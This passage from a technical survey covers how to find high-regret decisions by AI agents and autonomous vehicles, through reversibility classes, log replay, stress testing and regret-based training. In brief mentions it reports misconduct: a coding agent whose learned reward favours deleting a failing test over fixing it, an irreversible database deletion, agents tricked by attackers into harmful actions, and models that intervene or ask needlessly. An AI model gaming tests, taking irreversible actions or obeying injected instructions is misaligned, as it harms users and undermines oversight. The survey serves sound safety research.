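An unknown preference doesn't always affect which choice is best. If the same apartment is best however one person ranks two of the options, the model should choose it without asking. It should ask only if no single choice is acceptable under every possible ranking. Information has value only if it could change the action, which is the same rule that made creeping forward worthwhile at the crossing. If no apartment meets the budget and commuting limits, asking about preferences can't help, and the model should propose the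 smallest permitted change to the limits.

GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.6% of 4,320 puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on the half of the puzzles where it should have acted. It intervened needlessly or gave an unusable reply in about 14% of those puzzles, but failed to intervene in under 1% of the others. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles where it should have acted.

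This looks like the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that newer models have become cautious. The two tests differ in almost every way, and Li and colleagues gave the models no tools, so no action had any effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro took both tests. With tools, it was much better at acting than at abstaining, yet in the puzzles it often intervened needlessly when a goal was left open. The setting probably explains at least some of the difference.

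The required format of the reply also affected the decisions. In a second set of 540 matched pairs, Li and colleagues added explicit instructions on what each kind of reply must contain. The share of pairs in which Astra got both decisions right rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Claude and Gemini also improved overall. The added instructions contained nothing about the apartments or meetings, so a tendency to ask too much under one prompt may largely disappear under another. An operator therefore has to test an agent with the exact instructions it will be given in deployment.

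### Basing caution on what can be undone

A designer can also base an agent's caution on how reversible an action is, without relying on the model's confidence. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes and assigns them to 536 tools that agents can call.

| Class | Typical action | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads information | 333 |
| R1 | Makes a change that the user can reverse exactly | 31 |
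| R2 | Makes a change that the user can make good, with a small accepted difference | 18 |
| R3 | Destroys something, with no effects outside the system | 39 |
| R4 | Reveals information to outsiders, or is unknown to the classifier | 115 |

By default, the program asks a person to approve actions rated R2 or above. An action counts as exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could retrieve the data. By Saturday morning it also failed the third, because rental firms had begun emergency manual work. The data was later recovered, but the firms had already lost hours to that work.

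The classes help to set L in the RiskEval threshold. Suppose completing a step is worth 1. If correcting a mistake takes half that value, L is 0.5 and the agent should go ahead when it is at least 33% confident. If the mistake is permanent and 1,000 times as bad as the step is good, the agent needs 99.9% confidence. Few models can support a claim of 99.9% confidence, so always requiring the agent to ask before such actions is safer than relying on the calculation. But the class alone can't set L, because a reversible action can still do great harm before anyone reverses it.

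The class assignments are themselves uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and agreed with the original class in only 75 cases. In 67 of the others, the new rating was more cautious. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might notice a change and who could reverse it. The review was not independent and doesn't show which ratings were right, but two careful designers could produce different lists.

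Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their program would have requested approval. In 29 runs, they could identify a harmful action that an attacker had tricked the agent into taking. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18 of these. Their program, which also requires approval before an agent sends anything out after reading data, would have caught all 29. It would have caught the extra 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, each rule would have produced about 1.6 requests per run, so a person supervising hundreds of runs a day would face hundreds of requests. The replay can't show how carefully that person would read them.

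Even a reliable undo can do damage if it comes late. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, an agent edited a file and a second person then made a legitimate change. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the second person's work. Merging the versions preserved the original and the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the program left the conflict for someone to resolve.

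## How can high-regret decisions be found in records of past operation?

Cars, robots and software agents usually record what they detected, what they did and what happened next. Engineers can later search these records for poor decisions, knowing much more than the system did at the time. A fleet records far more than anyone can review, so engineers need a score that ranks the worst episodes first.

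### Replaying an episode

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *A General Calibrated Regret Metric for Detecting and Mitigating Human-Robot Interaction Failures*, developed such a score for robots that predict what nearby people will do and plan around the prediction. It works as follows:

1. At each moment of a recorded episode, replace the robot's prediction of other people's actions with what they actually did.
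2. Given that behaviour, score the robot's own action and a list of alternatives.
3. Subtract the score of the robot's action from the best score on the list.
4. Average the differences over the episode, rank all the episodes, and keep those with the highest averages.

The result is a form of hindsight regret, because the comparator knows how the others behaved.

Suppose a car stops behind a truck, expecting it to move off, but the truck has broken down. Waiting gives a loss of 15 and overtaking would have given a loss of 3, so the regret is 12. In another episode, the car wrongly expects a van on the far side of the road to pull out. The van is never in the car's way, so the regret is 0. If both predictions are wrong by the same distance, average displacement error (the mean distance between predicted and actual positions) is the same for both episodes, even though only the first has any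 regret.

Replay misses poor decisions that happen to end well, such as driving past a parked van without slowing when nobody is behind it. Engineers can find these decisions only by pooling records of many similar situations and comparing the average regret of proceeding with that of slowing.

### From rewards to probabilities

If the planner has an explicit reward R, the regret at one moment is

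$$\max_{a} R(a,\hat a^{H}) - R(\hat a,\hat a^{H})$$

Here â is the robot's recorded action, âᴴ is what the other people actually did, and a ranges over the alternatives. Nakamura and colleagues argue that this difference is hard to compare between settings, because the achievable reward in a traffic jam is very different from that on an open road. They therefore replace rewards with probabilities:

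$$\max_{a} P(a\mid \hat a^{H},s,C) - P(\hat a\mid \hat a^{H},s,C)$$

P is the probability that the planner would choose an action if it were given the others' future actions, s is the current state, and C is the surroundings, such as the road map. A planner with a reward can give each action a probability proportional to e^R. A planner that learned by imitating examples may have no reward, but it can still supply probabilities.

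In one example, two scenes have almost equal regrets of 11.4 and 11.7 when regret is measured in reward, but 0.56 and 0.34 when it is measured in probability. If an action's probability is proportional to e^R, where R is its reward, an action 11 points below the best has a probability of nearly zero, so its regret is roughly the probability of the best action. The second scene has a lower probability-based regret because other good actions share more of the probability.

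This makes the score depend on how engineers write the list. If the list has one good action and one terrible one, choosing the terrible one gives a regret of almost 1. Listing three nearly identical versions of the good action instead of one lowers the regret to about 0.33, although the robot's mistake is the same.

The conversion also doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. One version of the paper compares a needless lane change, which loses a small amount δ, with driving too close to a deer, which loses 100. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives a probability-based regret of 0.05 for the lane change and almost 1 for the deer, although the paper gives about 1 − δ for both. The conversion caps large regrets at 1 without raising small ones, so engineers would still have to rescale the rewards for each setting. They may not want to, since a needless lane change does much less harm than hitting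 a deer.

### Ninety-six simulated scenes

Nakamura and colleagues tested the score on 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The car's prediction model had learned from real driving in Boston and Singapore, while another program controlled the simulated drivers. The researchers compared the 20 scenes with the highest average regret to the 20 selected using other measures.

The reward-based and probability-based versions shared 19 of their 20 selected scenes. The probability-based version's other scene showed the car driving through stopped traffic, while the reward-based version's showed it being slightly cautious near stationary vehicles. One differing scene is too little to show that the conversion improves the ranking, so the conversion's clearest benefit is that it works without a reward.

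Average displacement error and the regret scores had only seven of their 20 selected scenes (35%) in common. Two random sets of 20 would share about four. In one scene with a large displacement error but low regret, the car repeatedly predicted that a distant vehicle would change lanes. A third kind of measure flags a scene if the reward is unusually low compared with what the planner predicted. It flagged all 96 scenes, probably because the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the predicted rewards were badly wrong.

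The probability-based score was also tested on a small wheeled robot that chooses between two destinations and should avoid a person walking nearby. Its planner had learned from 10,000 artificial examples and had no reward. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction brought the robot unexpectedly close to the person, 0.078 in an ordinary encounter, and 0.053 when the prediction was wrong but didn't matter. The score ranked the encounters correctly, but three are too few to estimate how often it would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

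### Retraining on the worst scenes

High-regret scenes might also be good training data, because training on them could correct the prediction model's errors. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues held out 20 of the 96 scenes and retrained part of the model on different selections from the other 76. They repeated each retraining with three random seeds. The table gives the averages on the held-out high-regret scenes.

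| Training data | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 lowest-regret scenes | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 random scenes | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 highest-regret scenes | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Training on the highest-regret scenes reduced collision cost about twice as much as training on random scenes. It also left performance on the held-out low-regret scenes about the same. But only three of the held-out scenes were high-regret, so a single scene could account for much of the difference. The reported variation between seeds doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of scenes, because every seed used the same three.

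Average regret fell no further than it did with random data. Even data from the lowest-regret scenes reduced it by nearly half, which suggests that much of the gain came from adapting to the simulator's drivers. Selection may also explain some of the fall. The three scenes were chosen because the original model did badly in them, so a changed model might do better there even if it were no better overall.

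Training on all the data worked best, so selecting scenes makes sense mainly when there are too many to use them all. The training method also mattered, because the original one penalised the model for predicting collisions, which conflicts with learning from scenes full of them. In a test with one seed, retraining with all the original penalties raised collision cost to 14.5, which was worse than not retraining.

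Averaging regret over 20 seconds can hide a brief mistake. A scene with a regret of 0.9 for one second and zero for the rest averages 0.045, which is lower than a scene with a constant regret of 0.05. Ranking scenes by their worst moment avoids this, but in a single-seed comparison it gave a slightly higher collision cost (4.7 against 4.3).

### Measuring how far the plan changes

Planner-centred metrics judge a perception or prediction program by its effect on the plan. The best known is planning KL-divergence (PKL), which *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced for object detectors. A planner that has learned from recorded driving produces probabilities for the car's future positions, first using the true objects and then using the detected ones. PKL adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

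$$\sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{KL}\Big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*}_{\le t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\Big)$$

x is the car's position, o* the true objects and A(s) the objects detected from the sensor data s. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the calculation looks up to four seconds ahead, and a perfect detector scores 0.

Like regret, PKL ignores errors that don't affect the plan, but it measures how much the plan changes, not how much worse it becomes. Suppose a detector misses a crate, and the planner switches from a 99% chance of passing on the left to a 99% chance of passing on the right, which is just as safe. The divergence is 4.5, the same as if the detector missed a pedestrian and the planner switched from a 99% chance of braking to a 99% chance of continuing.

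*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects to PKL's assumption that a bigger change in the plan has worse consequences, and proposes a measure based on the planner's utility. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids PKL's divergence because the divergence assumes some randomness in the controller or the data. If a planner always picks one path, the divergence is 0 when the path stays the same and infinite when it changes at all.

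PKL is still useful for comparing detectors before a car drives with them, since it needs only labelled scenes and a planner. But neither PKL nor high regret proves that better predictions would have led to a better action. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes cases in which researchers corrected a driving model's internal prediction of another vehicle, and the model's plan stayed the same or got worse. Engineers can check for this by replacing the planner's predictions with what other road users actually did. If the planner still picks the poor action, the fault lies at least partly in the planner.

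### When other people would have reacted

Replaying a log with a different action assumes that everyone else would have done the same thing whatever the autonomous system did. Suppose a car waits to merge, at a loss of 10, while a driver in the next lane keeps up speed. In the replay, merging causes a collision and a loss of 100, so waiting has no regret. But the driver might have made room for the car. If so, merging would have lost nothing, and waiting had a regret of 10.

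The error can also favour a reckless action. If the car cuts in and the driver brakes hard, the replay treats the braking as something that would have happened anyway. The probability-based score can understate regret for another reason when the planner learned from examples of people and robots together. Drivers in those examples may brake hard mainly because someone has cut in, so the planner rates cutting in as likely given the hard braking, and the action appears to have low regret. This is a form of confounding, in which a pattern in the records is mistaken for the effect of an action.

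Holding other people's behaviour fixed is most reasonable over short periods. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, limit their analysis to about a second after the car changes its action, because drivers take about that long to notice and respond. For a software agent, even one step can be too long. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action and ran the agent again. At the next step, the new run's action matched the original's in only 28% of cases, and the two runs' pages had a word-overlap score of 0.52, where 1 means the same words. The rest of the original record was therefore little use for judging the alternative.

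A learned world model, a program that predicts future observations from past ones and an action, could in principle generate everyone's reactions. But it can omit the event that made the episode worth studying. Suppose a car slows beside a van and a child then runs out. If the model gets only the video from before the child appeared, it will probably generate an empty road. Proceeding would then appear to have a loss of zero and slowing a regret of 3, even though the car would have hit the child if it had proceeded.

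Zhang and colleagues set out the causal remedy in three steps. Abduction uses the whole recording, including what happened later, to infer the actual situation. The next step changes the car's action, and the last predicts the result in that same situation. The difference lies in the information used:

$$p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^{+})\quad\text{instead of}\quad p(Y\mid H,a')$$

Y is the resulting video, a′ the alternative action, H the recording up to the decision and F⁺ the recording after it.

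The method was tested on 186 simulated cases that could be rerun with a different action. A video scored 0 if it matched a run without the event and 1 if it matched the true rerun. Two existing world models scored 0.38 and 0.31 when they used only the earlier recording. Their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the method moved what the camera later recorded into the new viewpoint and the model filled in the rest.

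This largely restores the missing event, but the other road users still follow their recorded paths. The test also measures how closely the videos match, so it doesn't show how much the estimates of regret would improve.

### Judging a system by its own standards

Replay can't detect a wrong objective if the scores come from the planner's own reward or probabilities. For example, the coding agent's learned reward favoured deleting a failing test over fixing the fault. Under that reward, only the fix has any regret, so engineers using the ranking would be led to the runs in which the agent correctly fixed the fault. Similarly, a planner that imitates drivers who never slow down near schools would give slowing a low probability, so the score would flag a car that did slow down.

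An agent's own checks can also miss outright failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), such checks missed 55% of failures in the video game Kangaroo, and between 37.5% and 92% of failures when seven models had to adjust computing capacity to demand.

Judging recorded decisions by a standard from outside the system can help identify those with high regret. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) compares driving actions with alternatives using similar scenes from crash reports, so the judgment doesn't rest only on the planner's reward. Engineers can also replay the recorded decisions and score them with a separate reward, though they then need to justify the payoffs it assigns.

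The record can contain the same errors that misled the system. A replay of the 2023 Cruise collision that used the software's own estimate of the pedestrian's position could have rated pulling over as a good choice. Nakamura and colleagues warn that detection and tracking failures can make the regret score wrong in this way. In another of their tests, regret was high both when a simulated robot's sensor missed an obstacle and when it detected one that wasn't there, but they could calculate this only because they knew whether an obstacle was there. For real recordings, someone has to correct the positions using the raw sensor data and later frames before calculating regret.

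### Alternatives that nobody listed

A replay can compare an action only with the alternatives on its list, so an incomplete list can make the calculated reward-based regret too low. If every listed option ends in a collision with the same payoff, the calculated regret for the car's action is zero, even if an unlisted option would have avoided the collision.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show that the number of failures judged recoverable can depend heavily on which options are considered. They saved the full state of a simulated robot arm at regular intervals, then restored the saved states and ran different continuations from them, 128,340 in all. A failure counted as recoverable if, at some saved moment, an option had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. In one set of 66 failures, 14 were recoverable if the robot could only continue with its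 usual policy. When it could also use a scripted manoeuvre that released its grip if necessary and drew the arm back, 34 were recoverable. In other conditions, the manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

Where a replay starts also limits which alternatives it can test. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts a simulation shortly before a failure and tests whether a modified planner avoids it. Starting much earlier could change the whole episode, but a late start leaves out earlier precautions, as in the dispute over Santa Monica.

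Failures can also be missing from the training data when no safe alternative is found. *RefineDrive* (2026) searches a bank of driving paths from many scenes and tests each one in the scene where the car failed. If none is safe, or the search runs out of time, the failure gets no corrected path. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, but others may be the cases where a new kind of manoeuvre is most needed.

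### Restoring the exact situation

Software agents can work in an environment that engineers can copy and restart, which removes the need to hold the rest of the record fixed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office for an online shop. Another language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The test restores the exact state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this five times and compares the results with five continuations from the original action:

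$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, a_t is the original action at step t, and a′ is its replacement. This estimates the regret of a_t relative to a′. A program determines success by checking the final refunds, stock changes, cancellations and emails, so the agent's assessment of its own work does not affect Y.

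The second term removes successes that would have happened without the replacement. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one run, the agent had left something out of a customer's email. Replacing the email led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. A different model proposed changing a refund one step earlier. That change led to no successes, while keeping the original refund led to three.

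Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Agreement with the other models about which step was decisive correlated only loosely with repairing the run (rank correlation 0.43).

With only five continuations of each kind, the estimate for a single run can have a standard error of about 32 percentage points. If an operator ranked thousands of runs this way, many would be near the top by luck, because picking the highest estimates favors those that are too high by chance. The test also includes only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, so it would probably exclude rare disasters, which may matter most to the operator.

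An agent may go wrong at an earlier step than the one that does the damage. For example, it might decide to issue an improper refund at one step and send the request at the next. To find the wrong decision, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the agent decide again at each step and reruns everything that follows. Deciding again at an early, harmless step can also change the outcome, because the agent gets another chance at the later, harmful one. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a new decision clearly changes the outcome.

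Two mistakes can also jointly cause a failure. Suppose a run fails only if the agent gets two steps wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Repeating either step alone prevents 70% of failures, and repeating both prevents 91%. Adding the separate effects gives 140%, which overstates their combined effect. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be repeated. This gives each step a share of 45.5%. In a test with these probabilities, the program estimated 44% and 45%.

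Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes and demonstrated it with simulated tools. With real tools, every rerun could send another email or issue another refund, so the operator needs a copy of the environment that is cut off from customers.

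## How can testing search for the situations where a policy's regret is highest?

Records of past operation contain only situations that a system has already encountered, which may not include the worst ones. Engineers can create new situations in a simulator and test a policy in them before anyone relies on it. Most of these situations are harmless, so the difficulty is finding the few in which the policy does much worse than it could have.

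### Why random tests miss rare failures

The simplest test draws situations at random, each about as often as it would occur in use, and counts the failures. This is slow when failures are rare. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a crash rate of about 1.9 per million miles for average US drivers. At that rate, a car would go more than 500,000 miles between crashes on average.

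Measuring the rate takes much longer than seeing one crash. If each run has a probability p of a crash, the number of runs needed to estimate p to within 30%, with 90% confidence, is about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx \frac{30}{p}$$

To estimate a crash rate, a test has to run until about thirty crashes have occurred. Feng and colleagues simulated an automated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway, in traffic modelled on real driving data. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs, so estimating its crash rate takes about 190 million runs. Testing a new version of the software would take another 190 million.

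### Rewarding a program for causing likely failures

Adaptive stress testing replaces random draws with a program that learns to cause failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set this up as a Markov decision process in which the tester makes the decisions. At each step it chooses the disturbances, which are the chance events that the tested system doesn't control, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move. A model based on data or expert knowledge gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in state s. The tester looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

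$$\text{maximise}\quad p(x_0\mid s_0)\times p(x_1\mid s_1)\times\cdots\times p(x_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1})\quad\text{with } s_T\in E$$

T is the step at which the run ends, and E is the set of states that count as failures. For a car, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) suggests counting collisions or near misses. The tester has to consider how likely a failure is because it can nearly always cause one, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment.

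The tester's reward has three parts:

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total. If everything else is certain, the tester ranks a failure that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.01 (total −4.6) above one that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each (total −6.9).

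The miss distance d measures how close a run came to failure, so the tester can make progress before it has caused one. But the penalty for missing must be large enough that any failure the engineers care about scores higher than any miss. If R_E is 0 and the penalty is just d, a fairly ordinary run that totals −1 and misses by 5 metres scores −6, which is higher than the score of a collision that totals −10.

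Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so their tester chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator rather than the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the tester could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It used tree search to choose seeds, with a bonus for those it had seldom tried, much like the bonus UCB1 gives to a seldom-used parcel grip.

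The tester looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. One of the three-aircraft cases involved a design problem. The systems coordinate in pairs, and all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

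The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the tester then picked the pilots' most troublesome manoeuvres. A later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 in about six million encounters simulated without such a search.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

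### Estimating a crash rate with fewer tests

A list of likely failures doesn't show how often a car will crash. Feng and colleagues kept the aim of estimating the rate but made the surrounding traffic more dangerous, then corrected for the change:

$$P(A)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A is a crash and x_i is everything that the surrounding traffic does in run i. P(x_i) is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and q(x_i) is its probability in the test. If a run with a dangerous cut-in is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in ordinary traffic, a crash in that run counts as a thousandth of a crash. This reweighting is called importance sampling.

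Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to set how likely the most critical nearby vehicle was to make a dangerous manoeuvre at each moment, while the other vehicles drove normally. Over 99% of the steps in the training runs contained no useful information about crashes, which had caused ordinary deep reinforcement learning to fail on a simpler version of the task. They removed those steps and trained on the rest.

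| Test | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed in the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

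On the simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic. After reweighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate from ordinary traffic within the test's precision. On the tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles. Driving 25 million runs there was impossible, so the two track speed-ups rely on calculated figures for ordinary traffic.

Reweighting works only if every kind of event that could cause a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. If the trained traffic never includes a child stepping out from behind a van, the estimate will leave out those crashes, whatever the weights. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, leaving weather and other conditions for later work. The weights also depend on the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model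 assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cutting in will be about half the true rate.

A crash rate also counts avoidable and unavoidable crashes alike. Engineers could use the same weights to estimate average regret by replacing P(A | x_i) with the regret of each run, but they would first have to work out what the car could have achieved in that run.

### Searching for avoidable failures

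A search for the greatest loss can lead engineers to situations where nothing would have helped.

| Situation | Policy's loss | Lowest achievable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck crosses into the lane too late for the car to avoid it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The car scrapes a parked trailer that it had room to pass | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first situation has five times the loss, but a better policy could improve only the second. Standard adaptive stress testing doesn't distinguish them either, because it scores the failures it finds only by how likely they are. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a version that also rewards severity, which would score the truck event higher if both events were equally likely.

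To search for regret, the tester also needs to know how well an alternative would have done. Lee and colleagues used an older system as the baseline. Their differential version runs two simulators side by side and rewards the tester when the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't. This is close to measuring regret relative to the older system.

One search compared ACAS X with TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system it was designed to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, the search returned 27,000 runs, and in 28 of these, aircraft nearly collided when using ACAS X but not when using TCAS. In some of the 28, TCAS had alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. When the two systems were swapped, the search found 39 near collisions that occurred with aircraft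 using TCAS but not ACAS X.

The two simulators share seeds, but the same seed can produce different pilot commands once the systems give different instructions. TCAS may therefore have avoided some of the near collisions partly by luck. This method also can't find a failure that both systems share, even if a third system would have prevented it.

### A second agent as the comparator

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train the comparator at the same time as the policy. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. A generator builds environments, such as mazes, and two agents try to solve each one. The protagonist is the agent that the engineers want to improve, and the antagonist provides the comparison. The estimated regret in environment θ is

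$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

where U is an agent's total reward, π^P the protagonist's policy and π^A the antagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving a maze and 0 for failing. The generator then gets 0 for a maze with no way through, because both agents fail, and 0 for a maze that both agents solve equally well. It gets 1 when only the antagonist solves the maze. If faster solutions get higher rewards, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist solves that one quickly. As the protagonist learns to solve these mazes, the generator has to make harder ones.

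Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two other ways of choosing training mazes. One placed obstacles at random. The other, a minimax generator, was rewarded for making the agent fail, even by building impossible mazes. They then tested the agents on mazes designed by a person.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax generator | 10% | 0% |
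| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each, so 18% means nine successes in 50 attempts. PAIRED clearly helped, but its agents still failed most attempts at both mazes.

PAIRED's practical method of calculating regret can also overstate it. To reduce noise, it subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. If both agents succeed half the time and each makes four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the real difference between the agents is zero. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and it makes highly random environments seem to have higher regret than they do.

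### Equilibrium, and why training may not reach it

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED would produce a minimax-regret policy if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Their proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss.

Suppose the protagonist's regret at equilibrium is v. The other player can't raise this regret by changing the environments, so no environment would produce a regret above v. The protagonist can't lower it by switching policies, so any other policy would have a regret of at least v against the current environments. Every other policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least as high as the protagonist's.

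The proof requires the generator and the antagonist to respond to the protagonist jointly. Suppose the antagonist can't solve long mazes and the generator never builds any. The generator gains nothing by building them, because the antagonist would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes it never sees. The protagonist's weakness on long mazes therefore stays hidden. Without joint responses, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment.

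Training may also never settle. In the earlier two-condition example, action A yields 8 in the first condition and 0 in the second, while action C yields 0 and 10. If the protagonist uses A, the generator learns to present the second condition, where regret is 10. The protagonist then learns C, so the generator switches to the first condition, where regret is 8, and the protagonist returns to A. If training stops at either point, the policy's worst-case regret is 10 (with A) or 8 (with C), although mixing the two actions in the right proportions would reduce it to about 4.4.

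Engineers who only want to test a finished policy can avoid this cycle by freezing the protagonist and training the other two, but the result still depends on how good the antagonist becomes.

### When the regret estimate measures something else

Many later methods estimate regret from the tested agent's own results, without a second agent. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the highest reward the agent has earned in an environment minus the reward it currently predicts, averaged over the steps of a run. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceeded the agent's predictions.

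In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates with lidar. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly from ones a trained agent never solved to ones it always solved. In a solvable layout where success earns a reward of 1, regret is one minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly. Both estimates could give high scores to layouts the agent had already mastered.

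This can happen with MaxMC if, for example, the agent always solves one layout but predicts a reward of only 0.6, and never solves another but predicts 0.3.

| | Highest reward so far | Predicted reward | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Never solved, though solvable | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 |

The estimate ranks the layouts in the wrong order. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the main cause is poor predictions, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its reward well. But even perfect predictions would not fix the second row. The predicted reward would be 0, and so would the estimated regret, because the agent has no record of succeeding on that layout.

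As an alternative, they trained agents on layouts with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. On the robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates over randomly drawn solvable layouts, but agents trained this way did better on the layouts they handled worst. The only method to match them used the true regret, which the researchers could calculate by restricting training to solvable layouts. Training on regret therefore worked, and the problem was the usual way of estimating it.

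If p is the agent's success rate on a layout, p(1 − p) is a good guide to what the agent can learn next. It is a poor guide for finding failures because it is zero for a solvable layout that the agent never solves, where regret is highest.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how they tested the finished agents. They drew 10,000 solvable layouts at random, ran each agent ten times on each, and selected the layouts where it did worst. They then ran the agent again on those layouts and reported only the new results, because the first results were partly bad luck and would have exaggerated the failures. This CVaR measure of success is more informative than an average over a few hand-made layouts. But because the layouts are drawn at random, a type that occurs once in a million would be missing from the sample 99% of the time.

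### Rare situations that reveal the wrong goal

High-regret situations can also reveal that a policy has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates skilfully but goes to the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

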